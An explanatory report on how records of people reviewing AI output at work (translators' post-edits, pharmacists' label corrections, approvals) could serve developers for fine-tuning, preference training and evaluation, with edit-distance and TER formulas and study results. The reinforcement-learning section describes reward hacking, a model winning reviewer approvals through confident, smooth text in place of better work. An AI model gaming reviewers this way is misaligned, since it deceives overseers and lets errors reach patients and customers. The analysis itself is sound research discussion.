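# Human review of AI output at work as a source of training and evaluation data for AI developers

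## What workplace review records, and what a developer could do with it

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Translators correct machine translations, doctors edit visit notes drafted by a model, and programmers accept or reject suggested code. The review is meant to stop mistakes from reaching customers or patients, but it also creates records. The employer's systems may hold the model's draft, the version that went out, and the time at which someone pressed "approve".

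The records left by workplace review could interest a developer, the organization that trains the model. Developers pay people to write good answers, compare outputs and mark mistakes. Workplace review seems to be much the same work, done by people who know the job and are paid by someone else. But there are reasons to doubt that developers could train or test models on the records. The records are held by the deployer, the organization that uses the model and employs the reviewers. Reviewers also aim to produce a correct document, which may take much less work than explaining what was wrong with the draft.

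### Rules that require a check

A review mandate is a rule, set by an employer, a contract or a law, that a person (the reviewer) must check AI output before anyone uses it.

Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a review by state government staff is complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is correct, appropriate for use and "something they are willing to stand behind". Professional bodies can set similar rules for their members. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the rule that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has applied worldwide since 9 March 2026. Where AI output materially affects a surveying service, the surveyor or firm must decide whether the output is reliable and put the decision in writing, and a named, qualified surveyor must accept responsibility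 for its use. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example from camera footage, the EU AI Act requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Workplace review doesn't always mean reading every word. For low-risk internal documents, Oregon asks the reviewer to scan the output and verify the facts that would do harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. For repetitive work like converting scanned pages to text, it accepts a check of a sample. When a firm automates the work or produces outputs in high volume, the surveyors' standard requires checks of random samples at regular intervals instead of a written decision on each output.

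### How many organizations check

The best-known figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly AI survey, but the answers date from July 2024. *The state of AI* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 830 respondents whose organizations regularly used generative AI, 27 percent said that employees review all of its output before use, and another 10 percent said that they review 81 to 99 percent. Thirty percent said that their organizations review a fifth or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that all output is reviewed.

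In the later editions, McKinsey asked instead whether organizations have a defined process for deciding how and when outputs need human validation. In *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 65 percent of "high performers" (the roughly 6 percent of respondents who credit AI with a significant effect on profit) reported having one, compared with 23 percent of the rest. That works out to about a quarter of respondents overall. A company with such a process may still check very little. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, ask about the same practice but give no share of output checked. They find that 40 percent of respondents at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. If anything, that probably lowers the fully checked share, though no survey here measures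 it.

Other surveys report more checking, mostly because their questions are easier to say yes to. In *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025, 84 percent of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking. Two thirds called it significant, and only 2 percent reported none. The respondents were the people responsible for technology in each business, and DSIT warns that the survey can't detect AI that staff use without the company's knowledge. A figure from Australia in November 2026 is less favourable. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reports on a YouGov study, paid for by the design-software company Figma, in which more than a quarter of businesses admitted that AI-generated work goes to customers unchecked.

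Written rules seem to be less common than checking. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 SurveyMonkey poll of 1,686 US workers and students, in which 55 percent of workers said their employer had no official policy on AI use. Some of those employers surely have a policy that their staff haven't heard of, and a worker without one may still be professionally or legally required to check. Still, a lot of workplace checking must be done out of habit, by people who haven't been told to keep a record.

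### What a record contains

A review record contains the input, the model's draft, the final text or decision the reviewer approved, and any record of the reviewer's reasons or the time the review took. For example, if a model drafted a medicine label from a prescription and a pharmacist corrected the dose, the record would contain the prescription, the draft label and the corrected label.

| Field | In the example | What a developer loses without it |
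|---|---|---|
| Input | The prescription, and the request for a label | The chance to run a newer model on the same task |
| Draft | "Take 50 mg daily" | Any sign of what the model got wrong |
| Final text or decision | "Take 5 mg daily" | The corrected answer |
| Reason | "Prescription is for 5 mg" | A way to separate an error from a matter of taste |
| Time taken | 40 seconds from opening to approval | A hint as to whether anyone read it |

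The record should also include the model version, since the developer may have already fixed an older version's errors. It should include a code for each reviewer as well, because a person's edits may reflect their own habits.

A rule that requires review doesn't necessarily produce a record like this. Oregon makes the review log optional and says it should show who reviewed what. It says an ordinary act such as signing a document or closing a ticket is often enough, with no new logging. A developer who obtained such a log would learn that a person approved a document on a certain day. The surveyors' standard requires much more writing, and in the field otherwise most likely to be blank. The surveyor must state the assumptions made, each concern about reliability, the reason for it, whether anything could lessen it, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. But the standard doesn't require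 the firm to store the model's draft with the corrected version, so a firm could comply fully and have good reasons on file without the text they refer to.

### What a developer could do with it

A language model generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, selecting each from candidates to which it has assigned probabilities. Training changes those probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model. The methods below differ in what determines which probabilities rise and which fall.

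In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs an input with a target text and adjusts the model to make it more likely to reproduce that target. Here the input would be the prescription and the target would be "Take 5 mg daily". The method does not use the draft, so a deployer that kept only inputs and final texts would still have usable data. However, the model learns from the whole target, including any errors the reviewer missed. If the label also carried the wrong patient's name and the pharmacist overlooked it, training would treat that name as correct.

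A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as better than the other. Any edit supplies one, with the final text as the better output and the draft as the worse. Training then raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, so it concentrates on where they differ, in this case a single number. This relies on the final text being better. That is safe to assume for the corrected dose, but much less so where the reviewer replaced a good sentence because the office has always phrased it another way.

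Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward, which is a number that scores an output. The model produces many outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. With review records, the simplest reward is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. But the pharmacist's verdict covers only the draft the pharmacist saw, while training keeps generating new drafts that nobody has judged. The developer must either keep collecting reviews or train a second model to predict what reviewers would decide. Another problem is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. A model can earn more approvals by making fewer mistakes or by writing in a smooth, confident way that reviewers approve without checking closely, and a reward based only on approvals doesn't distinguish between the two.

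Evaluation measures how well a model performs without changing it. The developer keeps some records out of training, runs a new version of the model on the stored inputs and compares the results with the final texts. This usually takes far less data than training. With 400 independent records, the standard error of a measured error rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. How the records came to be stored matters more than their number. If a company stores only the cases in which somebody complained or happened to look closely, a test built on them suffers from selective labels, meaning that correctness is known only for the cases that came to light through someone's choice. The random samples in the surveyors' standard are better in this respect because the selection does not depend on the reviewer's suspicion, but they still miss any errors the reviewer fails to see.

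### Measuring the size of a correction

Developers who have drafts and final texts need some way to express how much the reviewer changed. The usual measure is edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text, often divided by the draft's length. A program finds it by working through the two texts from the start. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the final text. Then

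D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if word i of the draft matches word j of the final text, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options stand for deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. When one of the texts is empty, the distance is just the number of words in the other.

Correcting "Take 50 mg daily" to "Take 5 mg daily" substitutes one word, so the distance is 1, and dividing by the draft's four words gives a normalized score of 0.25. (Counted in characters, it is one deletion in sixteen, or about 0.06, so the developer's choice of unit matters.) Changing the greeting "Hi" to "Dear Mrs Okafor" takes one substitution and two insertions in a one-word draft, which gives a score of 3, twelve times the word-based score for correcting a tenfold overdose.

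Longer documents make this worse. The same dose correction in a 400-word letter scores 0.0025, far less than any rewording of the opening line would. Edit distance is a fair measure of how much the reviewer typed, which may matter to a deployer who pays for the typing. But it's close to useless as a measure of how bad the model's error was unless someone also records which edits mattered. A developer who used low edit distance as a reward would mostly be training the model to match the reviewers' phrasing.

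### From an error to a usable signal

Suppose the model has made a real mistake. Six things have to happen before the developer can learn from it.

1. The reviewer reads the output. Where review is only a formality, approval doesn't depend on whether the output is right, and this is what "rubber-stamp review" means here. Even an honest reviewer who follows Oregon's low-risk procedure checks the critical facts and may skim the rest, so an unchanged sentence is weak evidence of a correct one.
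2. The reviewer notices the error. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs*, a guide for its staff, warns that AI tools can produce text that sounds convincing and is wrong. "50 mg" looks as ordinary as "5 mg" to anyone who hasn't opened the prescription.
3. The reviewer acts on it. The action may not be an edit. The British Columbia guide advises staff to reword the prompt if the output is flawed, and not to use the content at all if it seems biased.
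4. The system logs the act. A reworded prompt may show up as a fresh request with no link to the failed one, and a draft that someone quietly abandons may leave nothing. If the reviewer pastes the text into another program and corrects it there, the AI tool's log holds the draft alone.
5. The log reaches the developer. The surveyors' standard bars firms from uploading private or confidential data to an AI system unless the people affected have agreed in writing beforehand and the firm has taken reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable. Good records can be the hardest to share, because they contain the client's documents.
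6. The developer can tell why the reviewer acted. If the prescription said 5 mg, the correction is a grounded edit, a change that the information given to the model supports. If the pharmacist had telephoned the doctor and learned of a new dose, the stored edit looks identical, and training on it would teach the model to depart from the prescription in front of it.

The first three steps together determine the catch rate, the share of real errors that reviewers notice and correct or reject. If, hypothetically, each step succeeded nine times in ten, given that the one before it had, the catch rate would be 73 percent and only 53 percent of errors would end up as usable signals. Losing half might not matter much to a developer with millions of records, but the losses are also unlikely to be random, which is a more serious problem. Misspelled names are more likely to reach the log than plausible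 wrong doses, so more records of the same kind would mostly add more misspelled names.

Records also contain edits that don't correct an error, like the greeting above, and the developer can't easily identify them unless a reason is recorded.

Each of the following cases tests some of these steps. For example, the case of doctors who receive messages with planted errors tests the second step, and the dispute over GitHub Copilot's data is about the fifth. Translators come first because they have been correcting machine drafts for longer than most.

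## Translators correcting machine translation

Translators call correcting a machine's draft post-editing, and the idea is nearly as old as machine translation. According to Hutchins (1997), Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, had by 1951 circulated papers proposing that human editors work on a text both before and after the machine. The Pan American Health Organization made post-editing routine. *Post-editing on-screen* (Vasconcellos, 1987) reports that the organization's Spanish–English system had supplied about 3.3 million words in its first seven years, to the end of 1986, and that professional translators did nearly all of the revising.

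Those translators also improved the system, but by hand. A translator who saw *núcleo* come out wrong could add dictionary entries that made it "nucleus" in biomedical texts and "core" in atomic ones, but first had to work out what general rule would fix the mistake. Training on post-edits automates that step. Since 2015 WMT, an annual machine translation conference, has encouraged this with a shared task on automatic post-editing. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, teams receive source texts, drafts from an unknown system and human corrections, and train models to make similar fixes.

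Post-editing involves three texts, according to ISO's standard for the work (2017): the source, the machine output and the final version. These are the input, draft and final text of a review record, so translation companies have been producing the right data for decades, but they haven't always kept all of it. Translators store finished translations with their sources in databases called translation memories so they can reuse them, but they have no such use for the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) say in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that organizations typically discard it.

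### Translation edit rate and HTER

Translation researchers have their own version of edit distance. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define translation edit rate (TER) as

TER = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations

TER also includes a fourth kind of edit, the shift, which moves a run of words to another place and counts as one edit however long the run is. If there are several references, the program counts the edits needed to match the closest one.

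In their example, the reference translation is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", which has 13 words. The machine translation was "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning the machine translation into the reference takes one shift ("this week" moves after "denied"), two substitutions ("the Saudis" becomes "Saudi Arabia") and one insertion ("American"). That is 4 edits over 13 words, or 31 percent.

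But the machine's sentence reads well, and its only fault is the missing "American". Human-targeted TER (HTER) addresses this by having a person correct the output until it is fluent and has the right meaning. The program then counts the edits between the two versions. Here the editor would insert one word, giving a score of 1/13, or about 8 percent.

Comparing a machine translation with its corrected version measures editing effort better than comparing it with an independent translation, because two good translators rarely choose the same words. Distance from an independent translation mixes mistakes with legitimate differences in wording, whereas an editor who starts from the draft keeps whatever was acceptable in it. Snover and colleagues tried both methods on 100 sentences that two systems had translated from Arabic. The average edit rate was 49.6 percent against four independent references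 and 33.5 percent against the corrected output. The rate against the corrected output, known as HTER, also correlated better with human quality scores (0.63 compared with 0.54).

In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (Karimova, Simianer and Riezler, 2017), translation students corrected machine translations of patents that already had professional translations. The raw drafts had an estimated TER of 56.3 against the professional versions, and the corrected texts had 54.9. By that measure the students barely improved the drafts, although their HTER, which compares the drafts with the corrected texts, was about 35.

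HTER is a less reliable measure of machine translation errors when it comes from ordinary work than when it comes from a laboratory. Snover's team coached its editors to make as few changes as possible, and they spent three to seven minutes on each sentence. A working translator has no reason to minimize edits and may well rewrite a sentence that was correct but dull.

### Systems that learned from post-edits

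The patent study also tested whether a system could learn while the translator worked. Twenty-nine students made about 4,500 corrections to machine translations from English into German. After each correction, the adapting system updated itself on the source sentence and its corrected translation before translating the next sentence. A fixed system also translated each document, and different students corrected the two versions.

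Adaptation lowered HTER by about 5 points and cut keystrokes and clicks per sentence by about 12, from 73. The estimated time saving of 3.7 percent was too small to distinguish from noise, and the students' practice over the five days made a much bigger difference. Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*, ran a similar study with experienced professionals and also found that adaptation reduced effort and improved translations.

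Some of what the adapting system learned was one person's taste. The fixed system translated "image recorder" inconsistently. One student settled on *Bildaufnahmeapparat*, and the adapting system then used that word, while the granted patent has *Bildaufnehmer*. This saved the student from retyping the word, but a developer using the same corrections to teach a model standard patent vocabulary would have taught it the wrong term.

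In a 2024 experiment, Berger and colleagues tested whether the drafts are worth keeping. They trained an open model, Tower-Base, on 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from the translation of Microsoft Office, all from the WMT task. Some versions received supervised fine-tuning on the corrected texts alone, some were trained on preference pairs made from the corrections and the drafts, and others received fine-tuning followed by preference training.

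Fine-tuning alone made both the corrections and the faulty drafts more likely, since the two texts share most of their words. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than the corrections'. On the German test set, the model gave the correction a higher probability than the draft in 58 percent of pairs before training, 62 percent after fine-tuning, and about 69 percent after preference training was added.

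| Scores on XCOMET-XL, an automatic quality measure (0–100) | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| Fine-tuned on corrections | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on preference pairs (best version) | 95.91 | 95.85 |
| The human corrections themselves | 95.55 | 95.29 |

The drafts added about 0.3 points in German and 0.6 in Russian. Both differences are statistically significant, but no human judges were involved, and a reader might not notice them. The large Russian gain from fine-tuning is also less impressive than it looks because, before fine-tuning, the model often translated its instructions instead of the text.

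Post-edits seem to be more useful when they contain something a general model couldn't know. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) used corrections from the software company SAP, whose dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer". The researchers collected 123,518 cases in which a translator had replaced the machine's choice of dictionary term with another term from the dictionary. Before training, a version of Tower-Base chose the translator's term 36.1 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on the corrections raised this to 53.7 percent, and the best combination of fine-tuning and preference training reached 56.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much more general model from April 2025, scored 43.5 percent. Its score fell to 37.1 percent when the researchers gave it the dictionary, presumably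 because a list of valid terms doesn't help much in choosing between them. A perfect score may be impossible for any model, since SAP's translators don't all choose the same term.

### Ratings from eBay's customers

It takes some work to correct a translation and almost none to rate one. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, had 148,000 star ratings from eBay customers, covering 69,412 product titles that the company had machine-translated from English into Spanish. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). The experts hardly agreed with each other either, so part of the trouble is that product titles are strings of keywords and hard to judge. Customers may also have been rating the product, the photograph or the whole transaction. They gave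 one title, for bush beans, a single star, and the experts gave it 4.66. (The translation had separated "King" from the variety name "Purple King", so the customers may have had a point.)

Kreutzer's team found that using star ratings of translated product titles as a reward did not improve the translation system. The system started with a score of 28.38 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Training with the ratings as a reward gave 28.19, and shuffling the ratings gave the same score. When the team instead used the five-star translations as target texts, the score rose to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. The system improved by learning what product titles look like, and selecting translations by rating added only 0.19 points.

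Customers' searches were more useful than their opinions. eBay had also logged which translated title a shopper clicked after searching in Spanish. The researchers rewarded the system for using the shopper's words, so that someone who typed *candado* for a lock would see *candado* and not *cerradura*. This reward raised the match with search words to 68 percent, from 63 percent when training on the same titles without it, while BLEU barely changed.

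These scores aren't comparable with the post-editing results, which come from other models, languages and measures. But the random-selection test suggests that some of the gain from fine-tuning on post-edits also probably comes from seeing more text of the right kind, whoever corrected it. The extra gain from preference training is better evidence that the corrections themselves matter, but that gain was small in the 2024 experiment.

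### Why translation suits this use

The source text contains nearly everything a translator needs to correct a draft. Most corrections are therefore grounded edits, and a model given the same source has a fair chance of learning them. The main exceptions are corrections that depend on house style and terminology, which a developer can often supply. In a 2026 Amazon experiment, researchers added the style guide and the relevant dictionary entries to the model's input, along with the English text.

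Correcting bad sentences is also part of a translator's paid job, whereas a customer who sees a bad product title can ignore it. The software divides the text into segments, usually sentences, so each correction is paired with the source sentence that explains it.

In translation, the records can also reach the developer easily. SAP supplied its own post-edits for research in which its staff took part. Amazon, the deployer, did the developer's work itself by downloading an open-weight model and training it on Amazon's post-edits, so the records could stay inside the company. A translation agency can't count on using post-edits in these ways, because the documents belong to its clients.

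### What the corrections leave out

A translator who starts from a draft keeps wording that they would not have chosen. Because of this anchoring, the final text depends partly on which draft the translator saw. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared post-edited texts with translations from scratch in five translation directions. Translated text already tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, and closer to the source language. Toral calls post-edited text "an exacerbated translationese", meaning that it shows these traits more strongly. However, Toral notes that other studies had found post-edited translations to be as good as unaided ones or better.

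Translators sometimes anchor on the machine's draft deliberately. At the Pan American Health Organization, Vasconcellos trained translators to leave the main pieces of information where the machine had put them, often by changing only a preposition. She called this a "quick fix" and argued that it was both faster and more faithful to the original. Translators can also anchor on the draft through oversight, as the first editors did in Snover's experiment. When a second group checked the corrected sentences without seeing the machine output, they changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small errors such as a wrong tense.

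Anchoring causes trouble when a company changes models. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes the Amazon experiment, which tried to improve GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight large language model, using English–Hindi corrections of drafts from older systems. The corrections had an average TER of 43 percent against the old drafts and 52 percent against the new model's translations. Part of that gap is harmless, since a translator should leave correct wording alone.

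The team fine-tuned the model to imitate about 24,000 selected corrections that modernized the style or fixed punctuation. The share of segments that passed all seven of the team's quality checks, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose by only 1.8 percentage points. Standard preference training made no measurable difference.

Amazon's own method gained 14.9 points, or 13.8 when professional translators did the checking. It makes both the old draft and its correction less likely, the draft more so, and penalizes the model if it becomes less likely to produce its own original translation. In effect, the model learns to avoid what the translators changed without copying their corrections. However, the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 percentage points because the model sometimes simplified too much. With unselected English–Turkish corrections, the overall gain was 4.6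 points.

The same post-edits would also have misled a developer who used them to choose a model. When Dhaipule and colleagues scored the models by BLEU overlap with the post-edits, the imitating model came first with 45.8, and the untrained model scored 37.4. The version that passed the most quality checks came last, with 36.4.

The amount of editing also depends on who does it. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) gave translators and researchers who specialized in the subject the same instructions for correcting French machine translations of research abstracts. For the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the machine translations averaged 175 words, the translators' versions 177, and the specialists' versions 196. The specialists were encouraged to edit their own papers, so some of the extra words may reflect what they knew about the research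 rather than what the English said, which would make those edits ungrounded.

Editing time is no easier to interpret. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found in *QE4PE* that it depended more on a translator's usual speed than on whether the screen highlighted likely errors, so a quick approval may only mean that the translator works quickly. Reviewers' expectations also affect how much they edit. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), reviewers whose job was to check finished translations received some raw machine output, and changed it less than some texts that a post-editor had already corrected. One remedy is to model each person separately, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) did in *PePe* with edits from users of a live translation service. Their system did better than the alternatives they tested, but it requires knowing who made each edit.

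ISO distinguishes full post-editing, which should match human translation, from light post-editing, which aims at "a merely comprehensible text". A translator hired for light post-editing can leave a clumsy sentence unchanged and still fulfill the contract. The stored record looks the same as if a careful translator had found nothing to fix, so the developer needs to know the terms of the job before treating unchanged text as correct.

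Research on correcting the output of large language models still lags behind research on older systems. *APEX-VW* (2026) is a set of English–Spanish health texts that professionals corrected in full, and it includes drafts from an OpenAI model. However, one linguist corrected all the DeepL and ModernMT drafts and another corrected all those from Language Weaver and OpenAI, so a difference in edit rates between DeepL and OpenAI could come from the linguists. Some developers now use models instead of people to make corrections. For the training data in *North Small Translate*, one of Cohere's systems wrote the draft and a stronger language model post-edited it. This avoids the cost of translators and the problem of old drafts, but a stronger model cannot determine which of 27 words for "transfer" SAP prefers unless someone at SAP has corrected it.

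## A writing assistant trained on simulated users' edits

Researchers need thousands of edited drafts to compare ways of learning from edits, but companies rarely publish theirs. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) instead used one language model to simulate a user who edits another model's summaries and emails. They also worked out in theory when each training method should succeed. Their formulas can be used to derive what happens when a reviewer changes nothing, which may be the most common record where people approve most of what they see.

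### Three ways to learn from one record

In each record, x is the context (the request and any documents that come with it), y is the assistant's draft and y′ is the text after editing. The probability that the model produces y from x is π(y | x), and π₀ is the model before training.

Over n records, supervised fine-tuning maximizes

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses y′ and y as a preference pair. It maximizes

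(1/n) Σ log σ( β log [π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)] − β log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Each ratio measures how much more probable a text has become since training began, so the score rises when the edited text gains on the draft.

The remaining method treats the edit distance c between y and y′ as a cost. The developer fits a function f that predicts the cost of a draft, by minimizing

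(1/n) Σ ( f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ )²

and then uses reinforcement learning to find the model whose drafts have the lowest average value of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The logarithm penalizes drifting from the original model. In the theory, f is also pessimistic: it assumes each draft will need the most editing that the records can't rule out, so the model gains nothing by writing strange drafts that no user has edited. This method uses how much the user changed but not what the user wrote. Misra and colleagues analyzed it but didn't test it because it is hard to implement.

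### Do users move drafts toward an ideal answer?

The theory defines an ideal model as the one that minimizes average edit cost plus the drift penalty. Its probabilities are

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) / β)

where c(x, y) is the average edit cost of draft y and ∝ means "in proportion to". "Ideal" here just means cheap to edit. If pharmacists never corrected a label that wrongly said 50 mg, its edit cost would be zero, and nothing in the formula would favour the right dose over it.

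Misra and colleagues then assume that edits lead toward this ideal. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′. For any two texts, they assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the ideal model is nine times as likely to write version A as version B, users are assumed to turn B into A nine times as often as they turn A into B. Another assumption is that, whatever the draft, a user has at least probability γ of reaching the best answer in a single edit. One round of editing therefore removes at least a fraction γ of the gap between what the model writes and what the ideal model would write. With γ at 0.5, one round at least halves the gap.

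These are strong conditions. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), an earlier paper, assumes that users return an improved answer, but typically not the best one. The newer equation also makes users' preferences depend on the original model, because π* contains π₀. If two texts take equal effort to edit, users are assumed to favor the one the model gave a higher probability. This is somewhat plausible, since reviewers do anchor on drafts.

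In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 real people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until they sounded like the participants' own writing. The edits made the drafts more like what each person wrote unaided, but on an automatic measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own. Participants nevertheless judged them just as representative of their style as their unaided writing. The study didn't cover office work, but if employees edit in the same way, γ is low.

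### When each method should win

Under these assumptions, fine-tuning on enough records brings the model's score within ε plus roughly (1 − γ) × D of the ideal model's, where D is the average gap between the original model and the ideal one. The number of records needed grows as 1/ε². More records shrink ε but don't reduce the second term, because a model that perfectly imitates users who only half fix their drafts will write half-fixed drafts. A developer can reduce that term by deploying the fine-tuned model, collecting edits of its new drafts and training again. With γ at 0.5, three such rounds would leave at most an eighth of the original gap, apart from sampling error.

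DPO has no leftover of this kind, but the amount of data it needs depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded drafts and edits represent the texts a trained model might write. The cost method works best when edit cost is easy to predict and the original model already writes near-ideal drafts fairly often.

Fine-tuning should therefore work best when editors are thorough or the original model was nearly right, and DPO when edits are partial but the records are broad enough. The cost method is the fallback when neither set of conditions holds. The theorems suggest which method will work best but don't prove it, because they only give amounts of data that are sufficient, and a method may need far less than its theorem requires.

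### The experiment

The two tasks, summarizing an article and writing an email from notes, come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). For each kind of source document, the simulated user has a fixed list of preferences that the assistant never sees. A progress report to a superior, for instance, should be "structured, straight to the points, respectful", with a professional greeting and closing. The assistant has to infer the kind of document from its text and the user's preferences from past edits.

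In the 2025 experiment, the assistant was Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B simulated the user. Both are open-weight models. A "strong" user enforced every preference on the list, while a "weak" user enforced a random subset each time. The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails with each kind of user, trained a separate model on each of the four sets, and tested each model three times on 200 new documents. The strong user did the editing in every test, whichever user had supplied the training data.

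The table shows the average edit distance per word of draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

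The top row shows roughly how much the scores vary by chance. The untrained model and the user who tests it are the same in each pair of columns, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.49 is due to chance.

Fine-tuning on thorough edits lowered the cost of summaries from 0.95 to 0.54, while fine-tuning on partial edits lowered it only to 0.93. That fits the theorem, although the 0.93 varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.19). When the team repeated the tests with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user, fine-tuning on partial edits helped a little, lowering the cost from 0.86 to 0.77.

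DPO beat fine-tuning on both tasks when the edits were partial. But on summaries with thorough edits it scored 1.08, worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team had to cut the repetition before scoring. A likely reason is that DPO rewards only the gap in probability between the edited text and the draft, which can widen even as both become less probable. The model may then write something unlike either.

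### The combined methods

Early ensembling trains one model on the DPO score plus a constant, λ, times the fine-tuning score. The added term rewards the model for keeping the edited text probable in absolute terms. On summaries, this did far better than either method alone, with costs of 0.21 and 0.36. But the model still sometimes used the wrong style, writing questions and answers for a text that should have had emojis and foreshadowing, and ordinary prose for one that should have had questions and answers.

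On emails with partial edits, the method scored 0.49 (lower is better), no better than the untrained assistant and much worse than DPO alone, which scored 0.34. Misra and colleagues suspect that their choice of λ was the cause. They chose it by measuring the probability each model assigned to 200 held-out edited texts, which may be a poor predictor of how much editing the model's own drafts will need. Amazon's translation researchers found a similar mismatch, in which overlap with old post-edits favoured the wrong model.

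Late ensembling keeps the fine-tuned, DPO and early-ensemble models and chooses among them while they are in use. In round t it picks the model with the lowest value of

C/N − α √(log t / N)

where C is the total edit cost of that model's drafts so far, N is the number of times it has had a turn, and α is a constant. The subtracted term gives little-used models another chance. The method didn't come first in any column, and on emails with thorough edits it did slightly worse than all three of the models it was choosing among, though the difference is within the noise. The paper prefers it because its largest shortfall from the best method was the smallest, at 0.159. Early ensembling's was 0.161, so there is really nothing between them.

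The tests with Llama 3.3 as the user gave much the same results. Early ensembling had the lowest cost in three columns and again did worse than DPO on emails with partial edits.

### What an unedited draft does

When the user changes nothing, y′ equals y, which the paper calls an empty edit. The record is the same whether the user checked the output carefully or approved it without checking. The effect of an empty edit depends on the formula.

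For an unedited draft, the two terms inside σ in DPO cancel. The record contributes log σ(0), or about −0.69, whatever the model's parameters are, so its gradient is zero. A developer could delete every unedited draft and get the same model after adjusting the size of the training steps.

Fine-tuning on an unedited draft makes the model more likely to produce that draft. This is appropriate if the draft was correct, but if nobody read it, the model is being trained on its own unchecked output.

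The cost method records c = 0, a perfect score. No correction, however good, can give a draft a better one.

Suppose a model writes "Take 50 mg daily" on the labels for 1,000 prescriptions of 5 mg. Pharmacists read 100 of the labels and correct them all, but approve the other 900 without reading them.

DPO learns from the 100 corrected labels, all of which favour "5". The 900 approvals go unused, which wastes potentially useful data but does no direct harm.

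The fine-tuning data has 900 targets of "50" and 100 of "5". If nothing in the prescriptions shows which labels went unread, the best-fitting model gives "50" a probability of 90 percent. An assistant that always chooses the most probable next word, as Misra's did, would keep writing "50" every time, despite the 100 correct examples.

It can be worse than that. If the model had originally given "50" a probability of 60 percent, and the pharmacists had approved all 1,000 labels unread, fine-tuning would push the figure toward 100. The model would become surer of its mistake without anyone having looked at it. (This happens because the assistant always writes its favourite. If it had drawn its drafts at random according to its probabilities, 40 percent of them would have said something else, and training on them would only have held the model where it was.)

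Each correction changes one word in four, which the cost method counts as a cost of 0.25. The average cost of writing "50 mg" across all 1,000 labels is 0.025, a tenth of what it should be. If pharmacists skip labels at random, a wrong dose still has a higher average cost than a right one, so training moves the model toward the right dose, but only weakly.

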